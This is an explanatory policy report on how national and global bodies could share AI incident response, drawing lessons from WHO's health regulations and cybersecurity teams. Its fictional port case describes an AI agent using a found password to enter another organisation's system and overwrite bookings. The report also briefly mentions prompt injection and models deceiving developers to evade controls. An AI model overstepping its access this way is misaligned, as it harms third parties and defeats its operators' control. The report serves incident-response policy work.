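# How to divide the detection, containment and remediation of AI incidents between national and global bodies

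## What is an AI incident, and what has to be done about one?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Somebody then has to notice it, stop it, repair the damage and find out why it happened. These jobs can fall to people in different countries who have never dealt with one another, which raises the question of how national and global bodies should divide them.

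A freight company in country A books berths for its ships with an AI agent, a program built on a language model that plans and carries out tasks by itself. The model's developer is also in country A. The agent runs on servers that the company rents from a cloud provider in country C. One night the agent fails to get a berth at a port in country B. It finds a port employee's password in an old shared file, logs in to the port's scheduling system and overwrites several thousand bookings to make room. Cranes stop, ships queue outside the harbour and a cargo of refrigerated medicine spoils. The port's engineers see scrambled records and suspect a hacker. The agent is still working while the freight company's staff are asleep.

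The case is fictional, so its facts are simpler than those of the real cross-border incidents of 2026. Country A is the home state, where the AI developer is based. Country B is the affected state, where the harm occurs. Country C is neither, but the machines are located there.

### Incident, near miss and hazard

The usual starting point is the vocabulary of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which one or more AI systems lead, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

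- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The list covers more than it appears to. Psychological harm falls under health, a company's financial losses fall under property, and deliberate misuse counts as use. The night at the port qualifies as an incident on at least two grounds, the stalled cranes and the medicine.

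In the same scheme, an AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. If the agent had logged in and tried to overwrite the bookings, but failed because the port's database refused all changes from outside the building, that would have been a near miss. The agent's tendency to try any password it finds is also a hazard, even on nights when it finds none.

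The OECD scheme also has tiers above the plain incident. A serious incident involves, for example, a death, serious harm to property or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure. The port incident could be classed either way, because the bookings can be restored from a backup but the medicine can't be recovered. Perset and Aranda leave that judgement to each jurisdiction. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources, so the definition comes close to including a need for outside help.

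Other definitions part ways with the OECD's over whether harm must have happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists this among seven choices that the designer of any reporting system has to make. California chose narrowly. Its law SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four types. Three require harm:

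- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), without authorisation and with death or injury as the result
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident

Only the remaining type requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The bill was once broader, but a California Legislature analysis lists an amendment that narrowed some categories to events that "actually result in harm".

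In cybersecurity, by contrast, an incident need not have caused harm. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guidance of the US standards agency NIST, uses a statutory definition of an incident as anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system or its information without lawful authority, so an intrusion counts even before it does any damage. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) does not require harm either. It defines an AI incident as behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards, beyond what society or an organisation will tolerate.

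| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | The agent overwrites the bookings | The database refuses the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (Perset and Aranda) | For an incident, yes; for a hazard, no | Incident | Hazard (near miss) |
| SB 53 (AGORA) | In three of four types | Outside the law, if nobody is hurt and losses stay under the threshold | Outside the law |
| NIST, cybersecurity (Nelson and colleagues) | No | Incident | Incident |
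| Japan AI Safety Institute | No | Incident | Incident, if it exceeds the tolerated risk |

Rules that require harm before an incident must be reported may have merits for enforcement, but they are a poor fit for early warning across borders. The person who sees the danger is often not the person who sees the harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about both SB 53 and the EU AI Act, whose categories of serious incident also require harm, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. A developer might watch its model help someone build a weapon and never learn what came of it. At the port, the developer's records could show an agent using somebody else's password, while the medicine spoils in a country where the developer has no staff. In such cases the developer cannot tell whether it has anything to report. There is still a decent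 case for requiring harm, because it gives companies a clear line and spares authorities a flood of reports about things that might have gone wrong.

Definitions also differ by the role AI plays. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes two categories for US guidance: attacks on an AI system, and harm from an AI system's misuse or malfunction. The port case is a malfunction. If someone had planted instructions in the old shared file for the agent to follow, which is called prompt injection, the case would fall into both categories. The categories can also overlap in cases of misuse. In a talk on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, McGregor argued that misuse becomes a security incident when a hosted model answers a request it was supposed to refuse. The category can determine which office responds, because NIST plans separate guidance for each.

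*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. These incidents happened before capable agents existed, so the figure is a weak guide to the mix of incidents today. It does suggest that a response system built only to handle attacks would have missed most of the early cases.

### The stages of a response

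Detection means noticing that an incident is under way and tracing it to an AI system. The port notices the incident within minutes, but tracing it takes longer because nothing in a scrambled database shows that an AI was involved. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, staff in many cases first detect an AI incident as an ordinary cyber incident, and only the analysis of its cause suggests that AI was involved. Detection produces an alert and, later, an attribution, which in the port's case is that the login came from a server at a certain cloud provider and that an agent was running on it.

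After the alert, responders assess how bad the incident is, how far it has spread and whether it is still going on. If the agent also holds passwords for three other ports, they should find that out at this stage. The assessment produces a severity rating and a list of people who need to know.

Notification means telling an authority or an affected party about an incident, and escalation means passing it to a higher or international body. Both should produce a message with enough information to act on, and international work on this is fairly advanced. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduces 88 possible reporting items to 29, seven of them mandatory, so that reports from different countries can be compared. It gives no guidance on what to do after an incident.

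That gap is easy to overlook because reporting and response sound like one activity. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, separates them by timing and direction. A report typically goes one way, from company to authority, after the event. Response happens in real time and runs in several directions between the company's own teams and the affected parties. The same slides warn that a duty to report is no substitute for the ability to respond. Response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness when *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sought the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts.

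Containment stops the incident from continuing or spreading. The port can cancel the stolen password, but someone else has to halt the agent. How precisely they can do that depends on what they can see. The Japan AI Safety Institute treats observability (how well people can follow what a system is doing) and controllability (how narrowly they can intervene) as separate capacities. An operator that can intervene but can't see the cause tends to shut down too much. For example, if the freight company is unsure which agent is to blame, it might switch off every agent it has and strand its own fleet.

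Remediation means repairing the damage and removing its cause, and these two tasks can fall to different countries. Country B has to restore the bookings, while country A has to stop the agent from using passwords it happens to find.

Investigation then establishes why the incident happened, and learning means sharing the findings with everyone who runs a similar system. AI incidents are harder to investigate than most because an agent that failed at a task may do the same task correctly the next day. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent board, modelled on those that investigate transport accidents, to find the root causes of significant incidents and issue safety recommendations.

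In practice, these stages overlap and can happen out of order. NIST's older guidance drew them as a circle, at a time when most incidents were narrow and responders could finish within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues replaced that picture, noting that recovery now often takes weeks or months, and they advise sharing many lessons as soon as someone identifies them. At the port, the engineers should cancel the password before they know who used it. Telling the cloud provider is both a notification and the quickest route to containment. If the freight company wipes the server to be safe, it destroys the logs that investigators will want. Giving the early stages to national bodies and the later ones to a global body would therefore break down on the first night.

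### Who can see what, and who can act

| Actor | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (A) | Requests to its model and the model's answers, if it hosts the model itself | Cut off the customer, change the model |
| Deploying business (A): the freight company | The agent's instructions, permissions and logs | Stop the agent, hand over the logs |
| Cloud provider (C) | The server, its traffic and the customer's account | Suspend the server, keep a copy of it |
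| Victim (B): the port | The damage and the suspicious login | Cancel the password, restore backups |
| National regulator (A, B or C) | What companies must report, and what it can demand | Issue orders and penalties, mostly within its own territory |
| National CSIRT (A, B or C) | Reports from organisations at home and teams abroad | Warn, advise, call its counterparts; it can seldom give orders |
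| AI safety institute | How models behave in tests | Try to reproduce the failure, advise on a fix |
| International body | What states, companies or the press pass on | Relay warnings, convene states, set common formats |

A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) handles cyber incidents for a country, a sector or an organisation. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

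Cloud providers deserve more attention than they usually get. Nelson and colleagues point out that a service provider may spot malicious activity before any one customer does, because it can compare events across all of them, and that it can sometimes use one customer's incident to protect the rest. But its contracts limit what it may share and determine whether it may suspend a customer's service without asking. By contrast, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, the closest thing to a global detection system, finds its cases in reputable news media, so it records incidents only after journalists have reported them. *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026) concludes more generally that no single organisation has all the critical facts, because companies now build AI systems from other companies' models, data and services. It proposes common data formats, shared response procedures and an early warning network.

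### Four tests for dividing the work

Deciding who should handle a given stage comes down to four tests.

1. Information: who has the facts that the stage needs?
2. Means and legal authority: who is technically able to act, and who has the right to?
3. Speed: how soon must the action come to be of any use?
4. Location: does the harm, or the action needed to deal with it, lie in another country?

In the port example, the agent has to be contained within minutes or hours. The port has the best information about the damage, but it can only block the agent from its own systems, which leaves the agent free to try the next port. The freight company, the developer and the cloud provider could each halt the agent, but none of them knows that anything is wrong. Country B's regulator knows, but it cannot give orders to a company in country C. Country C's regulator may have that power, but nothing harmful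 has happened in country C and nobody has alerted the regulator. An international body has neither the facts nor access to the server. Even if a treaty gave it authority over all three countries, it would still depend on somebody in country A or C to shut the agent down.

Repair and investigation are less urgent, so the work can be divided differently. The port can rebuild its schedule without foreign help, but it cannot fix the agent. Other ports that the agent deals with stay exposed until the freight company or the developer fixes it. Investigators in country B will want logs that are stored on a server in country C and belong to a company in country A, and they have weeks to request them through official channels.

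On the night of the incident, the port's engineers have a foreign network address but no phone number to call. A national focal point, one office per country that sends and receives urgent messages at any hour, would solve that part of the problem cheaply. Country C's law determines whether the person who answers there may shut down a paying customer's server at a foreigner's request.

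## How do countries and the World Health Organization share the work in a disease outbreak?

Public health has had designated contacts for reporting outbreaks since 2007, when the current International Health Regulations (IHR) took effect. Under this treaty, 196 states agree to watch for dangerous outbreaks, report them and respond to them. Countries detect and contain the outbreaks. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, passes warnings between countries, decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency, and offers advice and help, but it can't take over a country's response.

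States amended the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024, after talks that nearly collapsed over money, fairness and compliance. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the amended treaty text, which has been in force for most countries since 19 September 2025. It was put to use eight months later, in a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC).

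### An unknown illness in Ituri

The treaty divides detection among three levels of a country's health system. Clinics and communities must be able to notice more illness or death than expected for the time and place, report it immediately and start basic control measures. An intermediate level, such as a province, confirms the reports and sends urgent ones to national officials, who must be able to assess every urgent report within 48 hours.

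On 5 May 2026 WHO received an alert about an unknown illness with high mortality in Mongbwalu, a health zone in Ituri province in the eastern DRC. WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) reports that four health workers had died there within four days. Rapid response teams went to investigate. On 15 May the national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the cause as Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, and the government declared an outbreak the same day.

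By then the outbreak was already large. *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), from the EU's disease control agency (ECDC), gives 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths by 16 May, plus two confirmed cases in people who had travelled from the DRC. With this many cases, the virus had probably been spreading for weeks before the alert, while none of the treaty's international deadlines had started to run.

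### Which outbreaks a country must report

Countries don't have to tell WHO about every outbreak. Officials sort events with a "decision instrument", a flowchart in Annex 2 of the treaty, which has three entry points:

- Four diseases require notification even for a single case: smallpox, polio caused by wild-type virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS).
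- Diseases with a record of serious harm and rapid international spread always go through the flowchart's four questions. The treaty names yellow fever, West Nile fever, cholera, pneumonic plague and the viral haemorrhagic fevers, among them Ebola, Marburg and Lassa. Diseases that particularly worry one country or region also count, for example dengue, meningococcal disease or Rift Valley fever.
- Any other event of potential international concern goes through the same questions, even if nobody knows its cause. The 2024 amendments added clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause as an example, and COVID-19 first came to light as just such a cluster.

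If the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes, the country must notify WHO. The table shows the answers for the illness in Ituri as it looked on 5 May. They are reconstructed from the facts in the alert and may differ from the Congolese officials' answers.

| Question | Examples that point to yes | Ituri, 5 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Unusually many cases or deaths, cases among health staff, armed conflict that hinders the response, a need for outside help | Yes: high mortality and four dead health workers |
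| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | An unknown agent, unusually severe symptoms, the return of a disease that the country had eliminated | Yes: nobody knew the cause |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Links to similar cases abroad, a recent traveller among the first cases, heavy cross-border traffic | Probably: Ituri borders Uganda |
| Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions? | Restrictions after similar events in the past, exported goods as the suspected source, enquiries from foreign officials or media | Unclear until the laboratory had a result |

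The first two answers are enough to make the illness notifiable, so on this reading it was notifiable ten days before the laboratory identified the virus. A country that had to wait for a diagnosis would have lost those ten days, which makes a notification test based on suspicion very useful.

Under Article 8, a country whose officials know too little to answer the questions should still keep WHO informed and consult it about what to do. Before 2024, the article used "may" instead of "should".

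### An office that always answers

Each country sends its notifications through an office called a national focal point. This office and WHO's own contact points must be able to reach each other at all times. The focal point sends WHO the country's urgent messages, passes WHO's messages to the parts of government that need them, and gathers information from those responsible for disease surveillance, border posts, clinics and hospitals. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* describes focal points as "national centers, not individual persons". A center can be staffed day and night, and it can still receive WHO's messages when an employee changes jobs.

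The UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005*, a protocol for the British focal point, describes how communication with WHO works day to day. The UK Health Security Agency is the focal point for the UK and its overseas territories, with one phone number and one email address that work around the clock. Anyone with an urgent report should phone first and send the details in writing afterwards. No other British body should write to WHO directly about these matters. WHO phones or emails focal points with urgent news and posts the rest on a secure website that they can read.

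However, the agency needs the health ministry's sign-off to notify WHO, and even to send informal messages about events below the notification threshold. The 24-hour limit still applies, so a ministry that took two days to reply would put the country in breach.

The 2024 amendments require each country to have a National IHR Authority in addition to its focal point. The focal point handles communication, and the authority coordinates how the whole country carries out the treaty. One body may do both jobs, and in the UK both sit in the same agency. The change responds to an old weakness, which was that a focal point could be responsible for acting quickly but have no influence over the ministries that slowed it down. But the treaty gives the new authority no specific powers over those ministries and leaves each state to adjust its own laws "as appropriate".

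### The deadlines

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| National officials assess an urgent report | 48 hours |
| The country notifies WHO of a notifiable event | 24 hours after the assessment |
| The country answers WHO's request to verify a report | 24 hours for a first reply and for whatever information is available |
| A country reports evidence of a risk outside its territory, such as an infected traveller | 24 hours, as far as practicable |
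| WHO and the country try to agree on whether there is an international emergency | 48 hours |
| A country informs WHO of its own measures that seriously disrupt travel or trade | 48 hours after they begin, unless WHO has recommended them |

A country can therefore take three days after the first urgent report reaches national authorities and still be on time. The treaty sets no deadline in hours for the earlier stage, when a nurse or a villager notices something odd. Local staff must report "immediately", but no international body can check when they first had something to report.

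### What WHO may and may not do

WHO collects information on outbreaks itself, without waiting for governments to report them, and may use reports from other sources, such as the press or local doctors. Before acting on such a report, it must contact the country concerned and try to verify it. It must also make the report available to member states. It may keep the source's identity confidential only where it can justify doing so, which gives little protection to a doctor who bypasses the government.

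If the event could become an international emergency, WHO must offer to help assess it. The government may decline, but WHO should then share what it knows with other countries if the risk is large enough to justify it. Here too the old text had "may", and the change matters because sharing information is the main thing WHO can do against a government's wishes. Otherwise, WHO does not make a country's notification generally available to other countries until certain conditions are met, for instance that WHO has declared an emergency or confirmed international spread, or that the country lacks the capacity to stop the outbreak.

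WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other states through the spread of disease and potentially require a coordinated international response. The Director-General first consults the country where the event is happening, but the country has no veto. If the two can't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General consults an Emergency Committee of outside experts before deciding. The country may present its case to the committee but may not ask it to postpone its meeting for that purpose.

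There was no such dispute over Ituri. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* records that the Director-General consulted the states concerned and declared the emergency under the treaty's ordinary procedure. The declaration came on 17 May, two days after the laboratory result. Bernama's *WHO* (2026), a news agency report, adds that the Director-General did not find a "pandemic emergency", a higher tier created by the 2024 amendments. To qualify, a communicable disease must be doing, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely across several states, overwhelming their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid international action by whole governments and societies.

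A declaration lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travellers or handling goods. These lapse after three months unless WHO extends them. The treaty defines them as "non-binding advice", and they remain non-binding even when the higher tier is declared.

The treaty gives WHO no right to enter a country, so it can send experts to an outbreak only if the government requests them or accepts an offer. A government may also take stricter measures than WHO advises, such as turning away travellers from an affected region. It must then explain its health reasons, and WHO may ask it to reconsider. States that disagree over the treaty are supposed to negotiate, and arbitration is compulsory only for those that have agreed to it. The 2024 amendments set up a committee of all member states to support implementation, but its role is only "facilitative and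 consultative". WHO does not penalise a state that ignores its duties, though the state faces embarrassment and perhaps border closures by other countries.

### How well the system works

Setting up the offices was relatively easy, and by 2012 all but one of the member states had a focal point. The most detailed evidence on how well these offices can do their job comes from Packer, Halabi and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*. They invited all 196 focal points to answer 56 questions in October and November 2019, just before COVID-19, and 121 replied, 105 of them in full.

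Most focal points knew their job. 93% were mostly or entirely familiar with their duties, and 96% felt they had the expertise to discuss an event with WHO. The trouble lay around them:

- Over 10% had no system to make sure that WHO could reach them at all times, the most basic thing the treaty asks of them.
- Over 35% needed clearance from officials in other ministries or agencies before they could notify WHO.
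- Only 55% thought that most or all of their colleagues elsewhere in government knew how and when to involve them.
- 28% usually took 48 to 72 hours to notify WHO after deciding that an event was notifiable. Another 69% gave their usual time as 24 to 48 hours. The limit is 24.

These are self-reports, and 75 countries did not take part. Unreachable focal points are unlikely to fill in an online survey, so their true share is probably higher than 10%.

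*National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) combined the survey with 25 interviews and found no evidence that countries deliberately broke the rules. Focal points instead described other departments checking their documents and weighing how a notification might harm the country. They also felt that WHO's guidance neglected chemical and radiation events, which the treaty also covers. This suggests that an existing network may neglect a new kind of hazard that is added to its work.

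Reviewers have made similar complaints for years. The first committee to review the regulations wrote that "notification appears to have a high threshold in some countries". After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016, another committee found that many focal points lacked the authority, training and resources to do their job, and that senior officials knew little about them. During COVID-19, the chair of the next review committee again stressed that countries should empower focal points and involve them in emergency decisions.

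Studies of actual outbreaks show that detection takes longer than notification. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* covers 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019. In low-income countries, the median time to detection was 9 days and the median time to notification was 3 days. In middle- and high-income countries, the medians were 8 and 2 days. In Central Africa, the median time to detection was 16 days. Only 62% of the outbreaks had the dates needed to calculate the time to detection. If the worst-run responses also kept the worst records, the real delays were longer.

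A smaller study suggests the same conclusion. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* assessed 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022 against a target of seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify public health authorities, and seven days to complete the early response. Of 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever, 9 met the notification target and 7 met the detection target. Ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles took a median of 16 days to detect, and one took 157. None of those ten met all three targets. Notification in this study did not have to be to WHO, so the results are better evidence about national systems than about the treaty.

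Gaps in national surveillance help explain why detection is so slow. *Main challenges of the detection in the context of global health security* reviewed 94 countries' Joint External Evaluations, in which outside experts assess how ready a country is for health emergencies. In 59% of them, the country had no event-based surveillance or too little of it. Event-based surveillance picks up reports of unusual events rather than counting cases of known diseases, which is how countries find an unknown illness like the one in Ituri. In 26%, the experts found that hospitals or the private sector took too little part.

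It is harder to say how well governments respond when WHO contacts them first. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, complained in a 2026 statement to the World Health Assembly that WHO's latest report on the treaty lacked information on verification requests that countries had not addressed within 24 hours, and on why they had not.

The Ebola epidemic in the DRC, the second-largest on record, shows the limits of good communication. The emergency declaration came only 12 days after the alert, yet WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November. Of the 720 deaths in the preceding three weeks, 452 happened outside treatment centres.

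Xinhua's *WHO warns Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains concerning* (2026) reports that WHO had verified 81 attacks on healthcare since the outbreak began. It also describes an armed attack on 5 November that killed 66 civilians, interrupted the monitoring of more than 1,000 people who had been in contact with patients, and left three confirmed patients unaccounted for. Later that month, WHO (2026) updated its recommendations and called for better security, which it cannot provide itself.

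WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), published in late August, reports that Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July. Uganda was under the same treaty as the DRC and had the same adviser, though the comparison is imperfect because the DRC had a far larger outbreak in a conflict zone. Still, containment depended mostly on conditions inside each country, which a faster message to Geneva would not have changed.

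### Why governments hold back, and what the amendments changed

A government that reports an outbreak helps other countries but may harm itself, because tourists cancel and neighbours close borders or stop buying its food. In the survey by Packer and colleagues, 40% of focal points named possible damage to the country's public image as a factor in how promptly they notified WHO, and 33% named tourism or trade. A larger share, 53%, worried about what WHO would do with the information, such as passing it to other countries. Only 5% admitted they had ever decided against notifying a potential emergency, and one of them gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact".

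The decision instrument makes this tension worse in a way, because a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions is one of the four grounds for notifying. Governments must therefore report the events they have most reason to keep quiet. In return, the treaty bars other countries from restricting traffic more than they reasonably need to, but this protection is hard to rely on because WHO can only ask a country to reconsider its restrictions.

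The 2024 amendments mostly work by making it more attractive to cooperate. European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which reprints only the provisions that changed, includes these:

- WHO must work to remove barriers to fair access to vaccines, medicines and other health products during an emergency.
- A new financial mechanism is to help countries, developing ones in particular, find money for surveillance and response.
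- A country hurt by another's travel or trade measures can now ask the Director-General to arrange talks, which stay confidential unless the parties agree otherwise.

States rejected a proposal for an "early action alert", a warning level below a full emergency. The time limits did not change, and WHO's advice remained voluntary.

States could also reject the amendments. Most had until 19 July 2025 to do so, and the United States and Italy rejected them that month. The UK accepted them. Four states that had turned down an earlier set of amendments in 2022 had until March 2026 to decide. A country that rejects an amendment stays under the older text, so two versions of the rules are now in force. The American rejection is a bad sign for a similar treaty on AI, which would be worth much less without the United States because many of the leading developers are based there.

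### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Parts of this system would work well for AI incidents. These also require an office that can be reached at any hour and a test that lets people report before they know the cause, though the test would need its own criteria for AI. The political problem is also similar, because a country whose flagship company has caused damage abroad has much the same reasons to keep quiet as one with an outbreak just before its tourist season.

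The biggest difference between disease outbreaks and AI incidents is who holds the first evidence. Sick people go to clinics, and clinics report to a health ministry, so a government that wants to know about an outbreak has a fair chance of finding out. The first signs of an AI incident may be in a private developer's logs. The International Health Regulations bind states, and a state can't report what a company hasn't told it. If countries copied the treaty for AI, their national focal points might have nothing to report unless national law also required developers to report incidents to them.

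Assigning reporting duties by territory also causes problems. Under the IHR, a country must report events within its own territory. It must also report certain risks elsewhere, but only when they show up as infected people, disease-carrying animals or contaminated goods that cross a border. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, country B would have to report the port case because the harm occurred there, although it knew the least about the cause.

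AI incidents can also move faster than the treaty's deadlines. Country B could have taken 48 hours to assess the scrambled bookings and another 24 to report them without missing a deadline, but the agent did its damage in one night. Ebola spreads over days as people travel, while a faulty agent can reach ports on several continents within minutes and a flawed update can reach every customer at once. Deadlines measured in days might still suit the later work of comparing cases and warning other countries.

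AI incidents are easier to contain than disease outbreaks in one respect. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can cut off everyone's access at once, from anywhere. Nobody can do this with a virus, so the health regulations give no guidance on who may order it.

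## How do national and global cybersecurity teams share the work?

Cybersecurity also has a worldwide response network, but it grew without a treaty and nobody commands it. Universities, companies and governments set up response teams one at a time, and the teams worked out among themselves how to cooperate. Most of the law came later. When someone attacks a hospital from a foreign server, the national team still often gets help by asking a team abroad that has no duty to answer.

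### The worm of 1988 and the first response team

On 2 November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself between computers. He meant it as a harmless experiment, but it overloaded thousands of them and brought much of the Internet to a standstill. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes how computer scientists at American universities and research centres spent two days fighting it by phone and email. They succeeded largely because they already knew one another. Even so, some wondered whether the repair program they received was another virus.

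DARPA, the US defence research agency that sponsored the Internet, wanted something more reliable than an informal network of acquaintances. Within weeks it set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. DARPA announced the centre on 6 December, the first call came that night, and by the end of the week four people were working there part-time. Some early staff, who had no experience of computer security, answered the phone at any hour, wrote down the details and passed them to an expert. Recalling the planning, William Scherlis told Communications of the ACM that the centre also had to be a safe place for institutions to share information they might not want to make public.

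The founders expected other teams to follow, each looking after its own network. US agencies soon did, and the Energy Department had a team by February 1989, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *1988 Morris worm*. But the teams coordinated badly. When the WANK worm spread around the world in October 1989, analysts at several sites studied it separately, and small errors in their work kept them from seeing that they all had the same worm. According to FIRST's own history, teams also struggled with differences in language, time zone and standards. In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams formed a joint system, which took the name Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) two years later. Nine of the eleven founding members were US government agencies.

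Elsewhere, teams often began with a complaint from abroad. In 1991 two hackers in Denmark tried to get into NASA's computers. NASA contacted CERT/CC and the Danish computing centre that ran the network. The centre identified the hackers with help from CERT/CC and the police, and a Danish response team started that summer. In 1992 hackers used computers at three Australian universities to attack American and European government sites. NASA subsidised Australia's network connection, so the universities risked losing research money if they did nothing. The Australian government refused to fund a response team, but the universities started one anyway.

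In both cases, the affected state needed someone in another country to act. NASA had unusual leverage because it was paying for the other country's Internet connection, and few victims of an AI incident will be in that position.

The network became global slowly. In 1996, 42 of FIRST's 59 members were American. Japanese and Korean teams joined in 1998, South American teams in 2002 and African teams in 2010. Slayton and Clarke argue that the network spread unevenly because trust grew out of personal contact, which was easier between people who lived near each other and could attend the same meetings.

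### What FIRST does and does not do

FIRST's members are response teams rather than states, so a bank, a software company and a government can each have a team in it. BCS's *Transforming cyber incident response* reports 442 members from 90 countries, and membership has grown since.

New members have to earn trust. Under the early rules, an existing member had to nominate the team, and at least two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve it. The applicant had to state whom it served, how to reach it and how it would keep messages secure. Members built much of the remaining trust informally. Ken van Wyk, an early CERT/CC employee, told Slayton and Clarke that people talked more openly at the smaller technical meetings because the public could not attend, and that they went to a restaurant together afterwards.

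FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels by which a sender tells recipients how far they may pass on a message:

- **Red:** only the people who received it may have it.
- **Amber:** recipients may share it within their organisation and with its clients, if they need to know. A stricter version excludes the clients.
- **Green:** recipients may share it within their professional community, but not publicly.
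- **Clear:** anyone may have it.

FIRST can't enforce the labels in court, but other teams will hesitate to share again with someone who publishes a red message. That deterrent works reasonably well among people who expect to need each other again. The labels also remove one reason for silence, since a team can warn a colleague abroad without alerting the press.

FIRST does not run the response to an attack, though. It has no authority to search a server, order a company to fix a product or make a member answer an email. Unlike the World Health Organization, it cannot declare an emergency. Members rely on their own powers, which are modest for most national CSIRTs.

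### One flaw, seven manufacturers

Most of the network's routine work concerns flaws in software and hardware rather than attacks. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately, the manufacturer fixes it, and both publish afterwards. If the finder published it immediately, attackers would learn of the flaw before a fix was available.

LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, went through this process in 2023 and 2024. A program on an affected chip could read data that another program had left in the chip's memory. Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits used the flaw to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user.

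1. **Finder.** Trail of Bits discovered the flaw and kept it quiet.
2. **Coordinating team.** Seven manufacturers might have had the same problem, so from September 2023 Trail of Bits worked through CERT/CC, which brought them into one confidential process. With a single manufacturer, a finder would normally write to it directly.
3. **Vendors.** Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination turned out to have affected chips. Nvidia, Intel and Arm did not appear to.
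4. **CVE number.** The flaw received one identifier, CVE-2023-4969, for use by everybody.
5. **Patch.** Imagination released a fix in December 2023 and Apple fixed its newest chips, while AMD planned its repairs for March 2024.
6. **Publication.** Trail of Bits and CERT/CC published in January 2024, when some devices still had no patch.

CERT/CC could not force any of these companies to fix anything. It could set up the conversation and keep it confidential, and the prospect of publication gave the manufacturers a reason to hurry.

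Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, holds one record for each vulnerability. Each record has a number, so two teams on different continents can tell at once that they are discussing the same flaw and avoid the confusion that hampered the WANK analysts. Hundreds of organisations are allowed to assign these numbers. One of them, the password manager maker Passbolt, joined in December 2026 so that it no longer had to wait for another organisation when preparing a disclosure.

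Governments promote vulnerability disclosure but mostly leave it voluntary. In July 2026, American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies published joint guidance on setting up a disclosure programme (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

### What it costs to depend on one state

People worldwide use the CVE catalogue, but the United States pays for it. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs it under a contract with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In April 2025 MITRE warned the programme's board that the contract would expire the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) quotes the letter, in which MITRE predicted damage to national vulnerability databases, security tools and incident response. The existing records would have stayed online, but MITRE would have added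 no new ones.

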